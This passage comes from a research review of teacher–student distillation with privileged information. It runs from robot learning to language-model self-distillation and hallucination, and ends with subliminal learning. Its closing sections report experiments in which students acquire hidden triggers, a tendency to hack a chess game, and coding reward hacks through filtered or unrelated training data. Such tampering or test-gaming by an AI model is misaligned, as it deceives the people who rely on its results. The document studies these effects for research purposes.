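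The success rates also don't reflect how much slower the restricted teacher is. In Corners, an ordinary teacher reaches any corner in four steps, while a teacher that doesn't know the target has to visit the corners in turn, which takes at least 16 steps on average. Both count as 100% success because the time limit is 60 steps.

RAIL can reduce the retraining needed for later tasks. Mammadov and colleagues froze the encoders and trained a new policy to collect rubber ducks instead of health boxes, using only the teacher's observations. The student collected 83% of the ducks, compared with 84% after full retraining. They have shown this only for new tasks in the same surroundings.

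### Giving the hidden information only to the critic

Some reinforcement learning methods train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward. Only the actor runs on the robot. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the critic the simulator's state but gave the actor only images, so the actor had no actions from a privileged teacher to imitate.

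The game with the unequal doors shows why this avoids policy averaging. Suppose the student opens each door half the time. When left is correct, its expected reward is 1, so opening the left door earns 1 more than expected. When right is correct, its expected reward is 0.5, so opening the left door earns 0.5 less. On average, opening the left door earns 0.25 more than expected, and opening the right door earns 0.25 less. The student therefore learns to open the left door, because it averages the value of each action instead of a teacher's choices.

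The critic may also need the student's history. In the game where the student can listen before choosing a door, listening doesn't change which door is correct. A critic that is given only the reward's location therefore assigns the same value before and after listening, so listening seems only to reduce the student's return. A critic that is also given what the student has heard can account for the benefit of listening.

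*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* applies a related idea to recorded actions. The student imitates an action more strongly if it turned out better than expected, and privileged information helps estimate this more accurately. The information can come from extra sensors that the robot has only during training, so the method doesn't require a simulator.

The evidence on privileged critics is mixed. In the 2017 paper, students trained by DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off below the actor with a privileged critic. In *One Phase Is Enough*, a policy with such a critic also beat a two-stage student on a real arm. But on Mu and colleagues' hard tasks, the direct visual method had a privileged critic and still did much worse than distillation, even though it beat a leading visual method on three of four shared tasks. Reinforcement learning with a privileged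 critic also failed to solve Warrington and colleagues' two games within the training budget. A critic can score an action accurately only after the student has tried it, so it helps less when good actions are hard to find.

### What each repair requires

In ordinary distillation, the simulator has to produce the student's observations only in the second stage. The costs below are relative to that:

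| Repair | Main assumption | Extra simulation | Reward the teacher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | the teacher can label every state | reinforcement learning with the student's observations | none |
| COSIL | the same, plus a suitable target difference | the same, repeated for each target tried | none |
| TGRL | the teacher helps on at least part of the task | the same as ADVISOR, plus a reward-only learner | none |
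| Reinforcement learning after distillation | the student still tries the actions it needs | further training with the student's observations | none |
| CritiQ | the student can recover from wrong guesses | student runs, but fewer teacher labels | none |
| ReTRy | the simulator can restart from chosen states | reinforcement learning and extra teacher runs | none |
| A2D | engineers can retrain the teacher | student's observations throughout, but no separate first stage | 6.66 of 10.66 points in Frozen Lake |
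| Guided Policy Optimization | a suitable limit on the teacher's lead | both sets of observations throughout, in one joint run | most of what depends on hidden facts |
| RAIL | paired observations of every state | both sets of observations throughout, plus encoder training | everything that depends on hidden facts |
| Privileged critic | exploration finds some reward | student's observations throughout | no teacher |

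Running time doesn't depend only on the amount of simulation. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL took about four hours and reinforcement learning from images took seven, though both used the same number of simulated steps.

### Is a restricted teacher always safer?

A restricted teacher can't demonstrate behaviour that depends on facts the student will never have, but it can be harder to train. Without the stability loss, RAIL's teacher succeeded in only 55% of TunnelVision runs, with large differences between runs. On QuarterCheetah, Student-Informed Teacher Training reduced the teacher's reward from 2,187 to 963. Li and colleagues report that their method can fail when the teacher has too little information to learn quickly.

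Restricting the teacher can also discard useful knowledge. In Poisoned Doors, a teacher limited to the student's information, as in RAIL, would have to find the code by trial and error, which reinforcement learning failed to do. ADVISOR can use a teacher that already knows the code and supplies it to the student.

Hiding a cue from the teacher doesn't by itself reward the teacher for looking for it. The TunnelVision teacher learned to turn because collisions reduced its reward and turning revealed the next obstacle immediately. In Frozen Lake, no action by the student reveals the weak ice, so the best restricted teacher walks around it. Even when looking would help, the teacher has to try it during training and remember what it saw. The RAIL policies received at most the last few images, so they could not have learned to check a sign, walk a long way and then act on it.

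A restricted teacher may even learn a shortcut that a fully informed one would not. For example, a driving teacher that can see the pedestrians behind parked vans doesn't need to react to the vans. A teacher that can't see them may earn more reward by braking for every van, and the student can copy that rule with no imitation gap. None of these studies tested a restricted teacher's student where such a cue was no longer reliable.

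## Does the same failure appear when a language model's teacher knows the answer?

A similar failure appears, mainly in language models that have already learned to reason at length. In a method introduced in 2026, a model learns from a copy of itself that has the solution to each problem. Reasoning models trained this way often become less accurate, and some cite solutions they were never given. But the method improves some other models, and much of that improvement doesn't depend on the copy having the correct solution.

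### A model as its own teacher

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The Qwen3 models used in most of these experiments have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. In robotics terms, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution as well as the problem. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review this line of work and describe the training loop:

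1. The student reads the problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at every position in that answer it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The program measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the student's at each position, and averages the result over the answer.
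4. Training adjusts the student to reduce this average, while the teacher stays fixed.

If x is the problem, c the reference solution and y the student's answer of n tokens, the loss is

(1/n) Σₜ D( π_T(· | x, c, y_<t), π_S(· | x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is DAgger with tokens in place of motor commands.

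The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with one reward per complete answer, which doesn't show which tokens were mistakes. OPSD gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a larger model as the teacher.

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues proposed within days of OPSD, uses a different kind of privileged information. According to Robert and Qader, its teacher receives feedback from the environment, such as an error message from the student's program. The teacher also changes during training, but more slowly than the student.

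π-Distill, from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* by Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), is for agents that use software tools over many steps. The companies that sell the strongest agents often hide their reasoning, so others can record only what the agents do. Penaloza and colleagues collected successful runs from a stronger model and gave the teacher one of three things: the tool calls in full, only the names of the tools, or a hint summarizing the run.

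In π-Distill, the teacher writes the training text, whereas in OPSD the student does. The teacher and student share all their weights and train together. The teacher maximises

E[R] − β D_KL(π_T(· | s, I) ‖ π_S(· | s)),

where R is the reward for the task, s the conversation so far, I the hidden information and β the strength of the penalty. The student learns from the same runs without seeing I. The penalty keeps the teacher close to what the student would do, much like the one that Messikommer and colleagues used for a drone and a robot arm. On customer-service and travel-planning tasks, Penaloza and colleagues report that π-Distill beat the standard recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe had access to the stronger model's reasoning.

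### Why the signal discourages "wait"

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, worked out what the teacher's feedback rewards. In their version, the teacher and student share weights throughout, so any difference between them comes from the solution in the teacher's prompt. The signal for token yₜ is

uₜ = log [ π(yₜ | x, c, y_<t) / π(yₜ | x, y_<t) ].

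This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the hidden solution, given the problem and the text so far. It is positive if the solution makes the token more likely and negative if less likely.

Suppose that the student has just written a doubtful step and only two tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal u |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.41 |
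| "Wait" | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

Training lowers the student's probability of "Wait" towards 0.1. The student will then carry on nine times out of ten, although it is no better than before at telling whether the step was right.

Shen and colleagues measured the signal on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solving competition problems. Words such as "Given" and "holds" had strongly positive scores, while "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" had strongly negative ones. Some scores were below −20, meaning the solution made the token at least roughly 500 million times less likely.

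Policy averaging alone would not produce this result. If half of all doubtful steps are wrong, and the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.75 after a wrong step and 0.05 after a right one, the average is 0.4, so the student in the example would lose nothing. The harm comes from a teacher that gives "Wait" a low probability in both cases.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this failure. A student was heading for a wrong answer when it wrote "But wait", and a teacher that had the solution gave the two words scores of −1.96 and −4.97. Stopping to check is a way to gather information, which a fully informed teacher doesn't need to do.

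If the signal points the wrong way, reversing it should help. Shen and colleagues tested this on five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained each with reinforcement learning alone, with the usual self-distillation signal added, and with the reversed signal added. All five models did worse with the usual signal than with reinforcement learning alone, and 2.1 to 11.5 percentage points better with the reversed signal. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 22.7% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 57.4% after reinforcement learning alone, 30.6% with the usual signal and 65.7% with the reversed one.

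The experiment supports the account but doesn't show that words like "wait" were responsible, because the reversal affects every token. The reversed signal can also be unstable. Shen and colleagues switch it off whenever the teacher's predictions become too certain, and without that switch two of the Qwen models collapsed after about 90 training steps.

### What happens to reasoning models

Kaur and colleagues studied what they call thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained five of them by OPSD with full reference solutions. They then tested the models on three mathematics competitions, with 30 problems in each and 16 attempts at every problem:

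| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

Another experiment links the damage to the hidden solution. Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest student with the 8-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher also had the solution.

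The damage also depended on whether the student reasoned at length during training. Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy (59.0%) when the researchers turned its thinking mode off for training and on for the test. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which shares several authors with that paper, reports the same pattern for a related method. Training with thinking on lowered the same model's accuracy by 8.3 to 10.8 points on each competition, while training with it off largely preserved accuracy.

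The trained models did worse only when they were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they matched or beat the originals. With 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, the originals used the extra length, while the trained models wrote much shorter answers and matched the originals at best. The 4,096-token limit on training answers does not seem to explain this, because the student that improved under the larger teacher had trained with the same limit.

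The teacher's answers were also short. When Kaur and colleagues put the solution in the original model's prompt, it wrote much less and remained accurate. The student learned to write short answers without having the solution that kept the teacher's answers accurate. Similarly, the driving student copied PDM-Lite's narrow margins without having its exact measurements.

The researchers counted forks to see where the reasoning narrowed. They defined a fork as a position where the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. Giving a thinking model the full solution reduced the median share of forks in its text from 8.3% to 3.5%. The share stayed near 6% in a model tuned to follow instructions without long reasoning. This difference may be why OPSD damages thinking models more.

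The trained students also used slightly fewer words that signal a check or a change of mind. Per 1,000 tokens, words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35, and words such as "wait" and "actually" fell from 6.45 to 6.29. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that these declines don't establish why accuracy fell.

Later results give more reason for doubt. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by OPSD, and its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 52.5%. Yet it used hesitation words about as often as before, at 13.9 per 1,000 tokens compared with 13.7. The student did cite a solution to justify a step much more often. Phrases such as "the example solution" appeared in 13.6% of answers before training and 66.7% afterwards, although the prompt contained no solution. The researchers' list also includes phrases that need not refer to a solution, such as "the user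 said", which may account for some of the matches before training.

These citations combine two of the outcomes seen in robots. The student can copy the teacher's wording, because it can write any phrase the teacher can, but it can't read the next step from the solution as the teacher does. It therefore writes that a solution supports a step when it has no solution to consult.

### Less doubt and fewer different solutions

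Kim, Luo and colleagues had earlier described the loss of words that express uncertainty, which they call epistemic verbalization. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary of that work, the student's reasoning became shorter and more confident as the teacher had more information. This could help on problems like those in training but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics. Kaur and colleagues argue that losing these words is only the visible part of the problem, because reasoning can also branch at an ordinary word or symbol.

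A model can also lose variety while its average score improves. Robert and Qader report results from Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, who measured this on Qwen3-8B. Self-distillation raised pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The teacher in that study received one of the student's own correct answers, chosen at random. That answer usually followed the student's most common approach, so the teacher gave little support to rare but valid approaches. The student still chose individual tokens more randomly than a model trained by reinforcement learning did, so varied wording can hide a lack of different solutions.

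### What should the teacher see?

If showing a teacher the full solution does harm, showing it less might work better. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first divides the difference between teacher and student into a capability gap and an information gap. The capability gap exists because the teacher is the better model, and training can reduce it. The information gap exists because the teacher has seen something the student hasn't.

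DOPD separates the effect of the hidden hint from the teacher's greater capability by giving the hint to a copy of the student as well. Suppose the teacher, with the hint, gives the right next token a probability of 0.9, while the student without it gives 0.3. If the student's probability also rises to 0.9 with the hint, the gap came entirely from the hint, but if it stays at 0.3, the gap came from capability. DOPD trains the student hardest on tokens where the teacher remains more confident when both have the hint.

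Yu and colleagues then varied the hidden information. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher 8 billion. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench is a general benchmark:

| Hidden information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Hints for each step, with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Hints for each step, without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
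| Summarized hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

The student scored 60.4 on C-Eval before training, so training with final answers slightly lowered its score. Hints that described the steps without carrying them out were by far the most useful.

This comparison is weaker evidence about OPSD than it seems, because the teacher was a larger model and not a copy of the student. A third, stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrote the hints and may have added its own knowledge. Without hidden information, ordinary distillation scored higher on C-Eval (65.2) than DOPD did, so the hints' advantage over the best alternative was about 6 points instead of 8.

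In self-distillation, giving the teacher only the final answer seems to do less harm than giving it the full solution. Kaur and colleagues found that students whose teachers had only the answer stayed close to the original models' accuracy on long answers. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher received the student's own answer with only the wrong steps rewritten. This beat giving the teacher a reference solution by 5.27 points, perhaps because a reference solution changes the teacher's predictions everywhere, even where the student was already right.

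Anchored-residual guidance keeps the full solution but reduces its influence. Robert and Qader describe how it combines two sets of predictions from the teacher. One set, the anchor, comes from showing the teacher only the first half of a worked solution, without the answer. The other comes from showing it everything. The student's target is

q = p_anchor + 0.6 (p_full − p_anchor).

If the anchor gives "Wait" a probability of 0.3 and the fully informed teacher gives it 0.1, the target is 0.18. The student still loses some of its tendency to check, but less than if it copied the informed teacher. According to the review, this reduced shortcut events by more than 20%. The factor of 0.6 is the same for every token, even though the solution distorts the teacher's predictions much more at some tokens than at others.

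Chen and colleagues instead changed the teacher's activations while it scored the student. They estimated one direction associated with citing a solution and another associated with reconsidering a step, then subtracted the first and added the second. The student's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 61.1%, and its citations fell back to the original rate. Each change alone recovered only part of the loss, and a random change of the same size slightly lowered accuracy. The final accuracy is 1.7 points above the untrained model's, or six more correct answers out of 360, so the method reversed the loss but didn't clearly show that the solution helped.

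Telling the teacher to behave differently is simpler but may not work. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) prompts the teacher to understand the material and not to copy or paraphrase it. Chen and colleagues tried similar instructions, asking the teacher to double-check every step and not to mention the example, but their student did worse than with ordinary OPSD.

### Do the gains come from the solution?

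Several experiments have found that self-distillation helps. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reported that its method matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics, according to Robert and Qader. It used one short answer per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. SDPO solved 48.8% of the problems on a programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, OPSD raised a small student's average score on eight benchmarks from 39.1 to 42.5 with thinking off.

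Robert and Qader advise caution about small gains in this field. In a competition with 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points, and Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is random.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested whether the reference solution was responsible for the gains. They kept the student's thinking mode off during both training and testing, and varied what the teacher received. In some runs, the solution belonged to a different problem. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores were:

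| Teacher | After mathematics training | After science training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off, correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on, correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The student gained 24 points in mathematics when its teacher saw a correct solution, and 32 when the teacher saw a solution to another problem, so most of the improvement can't have come from learning what the correct solution contained. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar method that tells the teacher the example belongs to another problem. Shrestha and Tessier report that this also preserved or improved performance.

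A likely explanation for the gains is that training brought out reasoning the model could already do with its thinking mode on, but Shrestha and Tessier don't claim to have shown this. The student's predictions moved more towards that mode than towards the changes caused by the solution. However, they found much of the same movement when they repeated the measurement with teacher prompts from unrelated problems.

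With a thinking teacher, the correct solution did improve the 4-billion-parameter model on all three mathematics competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on two of them. But the smallest model did better on all three science benchmarks without it. The researchers used only Qwen3 models and trained each version once, and with single runs some of these differences may be chance.

Differences in how much the students already reason may explain both these gains and the losses that Kaur and colleagues found. A student with its thinking mode off has unused reasoning ability, so almost any teacher that encourages reasoning can help it, while a student that already reasons at length has less to gain and can lose its habit of checking its work. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying both the student's thinking mode and the teacher's information.

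### Had robotics already solved this problem?

Robert and Qader argue that robotics had already answered a closely related question. They say privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in deployment, and harmful if the student has to guess or memorise it. They cite the imitation gap as the failure, and Rapid Motor Adaptation, which trains a walking robot to estimate the privileged information from its own movements, as the right design. They add that self-distillation research has independently arrived at robotics' vocabulary without using its results.

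They are largely right about the history. The papers by Kaur, Shen, Chen, and Shrestha and Tessier cite none of the robotics work on privileged teachers, although some cite older theory about learning with privileged information. The robotics results on DAgger and on information-gathering actions would have given researchers reason to expect that a student of a fully informed teacher might stop checking its work.

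The rule about reconstruction is harder to apply to mathematics. A student can't find a pedestrian hidden behind a van by studying the camera image for longer, but with enough time it could work out a mathematical solution from the problem. If each problem has one fixed reference solution, the teacher's predictions depend only on the problem and the text so far, both of which the student sees. A student with unlimited computing power could therefore match the teacher exactly, and the imitation gap would be zero. A real student has to reason its way to the solution, and OPSD discourages some of the tokens it uses to reason.

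The rule also makes some wrong predictions. Robert and Qader rank the final answer as the riskiest information to give a teacher, yet in Kaur and colleagues' self-distillation experiments it did less harm than the full solution. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking. The rule doesn't explain why a solution to a different problem can train a better student than the correct solution. Robotics research had identified an important part of the failure, but had not established which hidden information would help a language model.

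## What carries over to distilling a more capable AI system?

The robotics results are a good guide to one failure of ordinary distillation, in which a student that learns from answers beyond its own knowledge also learns to answer when it should decline. They also suggest that students will skip checks their teachers did not need, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They give almost no reason to expect that a language model can pick up a teacher's trait from text that doesn't display the trait.

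### What does the teacher have that the student lacks?

In ordinary distillation, a stronger model writes answers and a weaker one learns to reproduce them. Both read the same prompt, so nobody has shown the teacher a solution. The teacher can still have several advantages:

| Teacher's advantage | Does the training text show it? | Can the student make up for it in deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | only the facts that the teacher writes down | sometimes, by searching |
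| Unseen reasoning | no | sometimes, by reasoning for itself |
| Tool results | only if engineers keep them in the transcript | yes, if it has the same tools |
| A system prompt (standing instructions) | not if engineers remove it | no |
| More computation | no | partly, by writing out more steps |

The policy-averaging result applies directly when the student lacks the teacher's system prompt or tool results. The student then receives the same text in two cases where the teacher acts differently because of something outside that text. The teacher's stored knowledge and extra computation create no imitation gap in the strict sense, because both models receive the same text. They belong to what Yu and colleagues call the capability gap. In practice, though, the effect on the student can be similar. A student that has never encountered either of two people's names may be unable to tell the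 people apart, just as a camera can't tell an empty street from one with a hidden pedestrian.

### Answers without the knowledge behind them

Suppose a teacher has learned the birth years of thousands of minor painters, and the student has never seen their names. Every training answer says that the painter "was born in" some year. If 50 years look equally likely to the student, the averaging formula gives each year a probability of 2%, but it gives the words before the year a probability of almost 100%. Asked about another unfamiliar painter, the student will state a year in the same confident wording as its teacher, and it will be right one time in 50. It would be better for the student to say that it doesn't know, but it won't learn to do so by imitating a teacher that always knew the answer.

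In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found an early sign of this problem. They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed the students had copied its style much better than its factual accuracy.

According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that a model learns facts that are new to it more slowly than facts that fit what it already knows. Once it has learned the new facts, it may make more errors about the old ones.

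Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

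Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones. Another possible explanation, by analogy with robotics, is that training rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. To test this, they invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. If the model were only learning a habit of answering, both sets should do equal harm. After a million invented facts, however, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the names became more like those of real cities.

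Their measure counts only questions that the model could answer before training. It therefore explains why a student forgets, but it can't show whether the student also makes up answers to questions the model couldn't answer before training.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing that. They took about 3,500 prompts with human-written answers and split each answer into claims. For every factual claim, they asked the untrained student five questions and sampled two replies to each. They counted the claim as known if the replies supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on at most two. By this test, the 4-billion-parameter student knew 79% of the factual claims.

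They then built three training sets from the same prompts. Each had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and only the share of known claims in the answers was meant to differ. Afterwards, they asked each student for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and checked the claims against outside sources:

| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported | Descriptions refused | Description claims supported |
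|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

All three students saw the same number of refusals in training. Yet the student whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused 214 biographies, while the one whose answers went beyond its knowledge refused 4. In this experiment, imitating answers beyond a student's knowledge made it less likely to decline and more likely to make false statements. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and the answers in the three training sets also differed somewhat in length.

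The careful student's biographies also contained fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the student trained on an even mixture. In a related experiment, a student trained on known claims refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

Training the student on its own answers did not solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues tried this, 34% of the student's biography claims were supported, compared with 36% after ordinary training. A model's answers include its mistakes, so they don't reliably show what it has learned.

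People wrote the original answers in these experiments, not a stronger model. But the averaging argument doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, and the results with ChatGPT's answers support the same conclusion. The evidence suggests that the same thing happens when the teacher is a more capable AI system, although it doesn't show this under the same controls.

### Checks that the teacher did not need

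Suppose a strong coding model can call every function in a library from memory, so it writes the calls without opening the documentation. A weaker model that imitates it will also skip the documentation, but may get a function's name wrong. The same problem arises when a robot learns from a teacher that never looked around, except that the skipped step is a camera movement rather than a search.

A strong teacher does not know everything, so it will sometimes search, and the student can learn from those examples to search when a question is obscure. But the student will learn the limits of the teacher's knowledge, not its own. It should search when the teacher knows an answer that it doesn't, but on those questions the teacher answers from memory.

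Selecting successful runs could make this worse. Penaloza and colleagues collected 15,885 successful runs of a stronger model on customer-service tasks to use as privileged information. Suppose a teacher is right 95% of the time without checking, and engineers keep only the runs that succeed. The recordings contain no case where skipping the check did harm, so a student that is right only half the time from memory gets no evidence from them that it should check.

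The closest evidence comes from self-distillation, after which some reasoning models checked their work less thoroughly. The teachers in those cases had the solution in their prompt, which is a much larger advantage than a better memory, so the prediction is a conjecture for ordinary distillation.

A direct test would compare two equally accurate teachers, one of which looks up facts even when it already knows them. Engineers could train a student on each teacher and count how often each student searches when it doesn't know the answer. If the conjecture is right, the student of the more careful teacher should search more and make fewer errors, even though the extra searches didn't make its teacher more accurate. Similarly, the revised driving teacher in *LEAD* scored no better than the old one but produced a better student.

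### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The averaging result describes only what a student does in situations like those in its training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that much else about the student can also change, an effect they named subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeated it:

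1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else.
3. A student that starts as the same model trains on the numbers, without the system prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found the same effect with politicians. A student trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, while one trained on sequences from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A simple classifier did little better than chance at telling a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones.

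The effect also had limits in their replication. Chess moves carried the preference less well than numbers did. Students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. One of the three models, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Other researchers disagreed about whether the effect depends on how engineers train the student. Many engineers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

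Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of that account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Because the best learning rate depends on the rank, they tuned it separately for each, and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect, as did more training data. Several standard ways of limiting how freely a student fits its data therefore make the hidden preference more likely to pass to the student, so LoRA is not the cause in itself.

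A test can easily miss the preference. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of replies under the same system prompt, but in only 0.9% under one that said it was Qwen. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked directly, yet still brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

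### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for cats is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether more complex traits could pass in the same way. Each of their students started from the same model as its teacher and trained on text that the researchers had filtered to remove signs of the trait:

| Teacher's trait | Training text | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
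|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Predicts the outputs of an arbitrary small network (share of variation explained) | lists of words and unrelated answers | 92% | 38% | 27% for a linear formula |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a male name |
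| Tries to cheat at chess by hacking the game | number sequences | nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The last result is the most relevant to shortcuts. The student learned only from numbers, then tried to tamper with a chess program in more than half of its games. Students of randomly altered teachers cheated no more than the original model, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the cheating.

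In all but the letter-counting experiment, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. When trained on the text alone, the student in the network experiment learned the right answer format but nothing about the network. The French trigger did transfer through text alone, but only with 50 times as many number sequences.

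These experiments show that distillation can pass on a harmful habit that no reader would notice in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues don't claim that this happens to a significant extent in commercial training, where the datasets would be much larger and more varied.

### Why the starting weights matter

The effect is much weaker, or absent, when the student starts from a different model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, its score went from 9.8% to 9.5%. Direct training raised the score to 81%, so Nemotron was able to learn the task.

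*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's system prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its internal activations in a particular direction. The student learns the same push because it helps to predict the teacher's numbers. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same direction for the same trait, which would explain why the effect seldom transfers between them. But Dubiński and colleagues found that steering vectors don't fully explain how skills transfer. A steering vector optimised for letter counting scored 0% on counts larger than those in training, while the student scored 11%.

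*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that preferences can still pass between different models when the training text is richer, such as a teacher's answers to a wide range of questions. It also reports that people or other models reading these answers can often spot faint traces of the preference, so part of this transfer is ordinary copying.

The evidence suggests that subliminal learning is a minor concern when a stronger model teaches an unrelated weaker one. It matters more when a company trains a new version of a model on text from an older version with the same starting weights, as in self-distillation.

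### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Filtering out a teacher's bad answers may not remove the habit behind them, even when traces of that habit are visible. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to treat the wrong case as a special exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

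Azarbal and colleagues gave the model a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked those with another model and by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, with the system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same type, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers left the system prompt in the same training examples, hacking fell. Removing the prompt therefore led to more hacking, even though every final answer in the training examples was honest.

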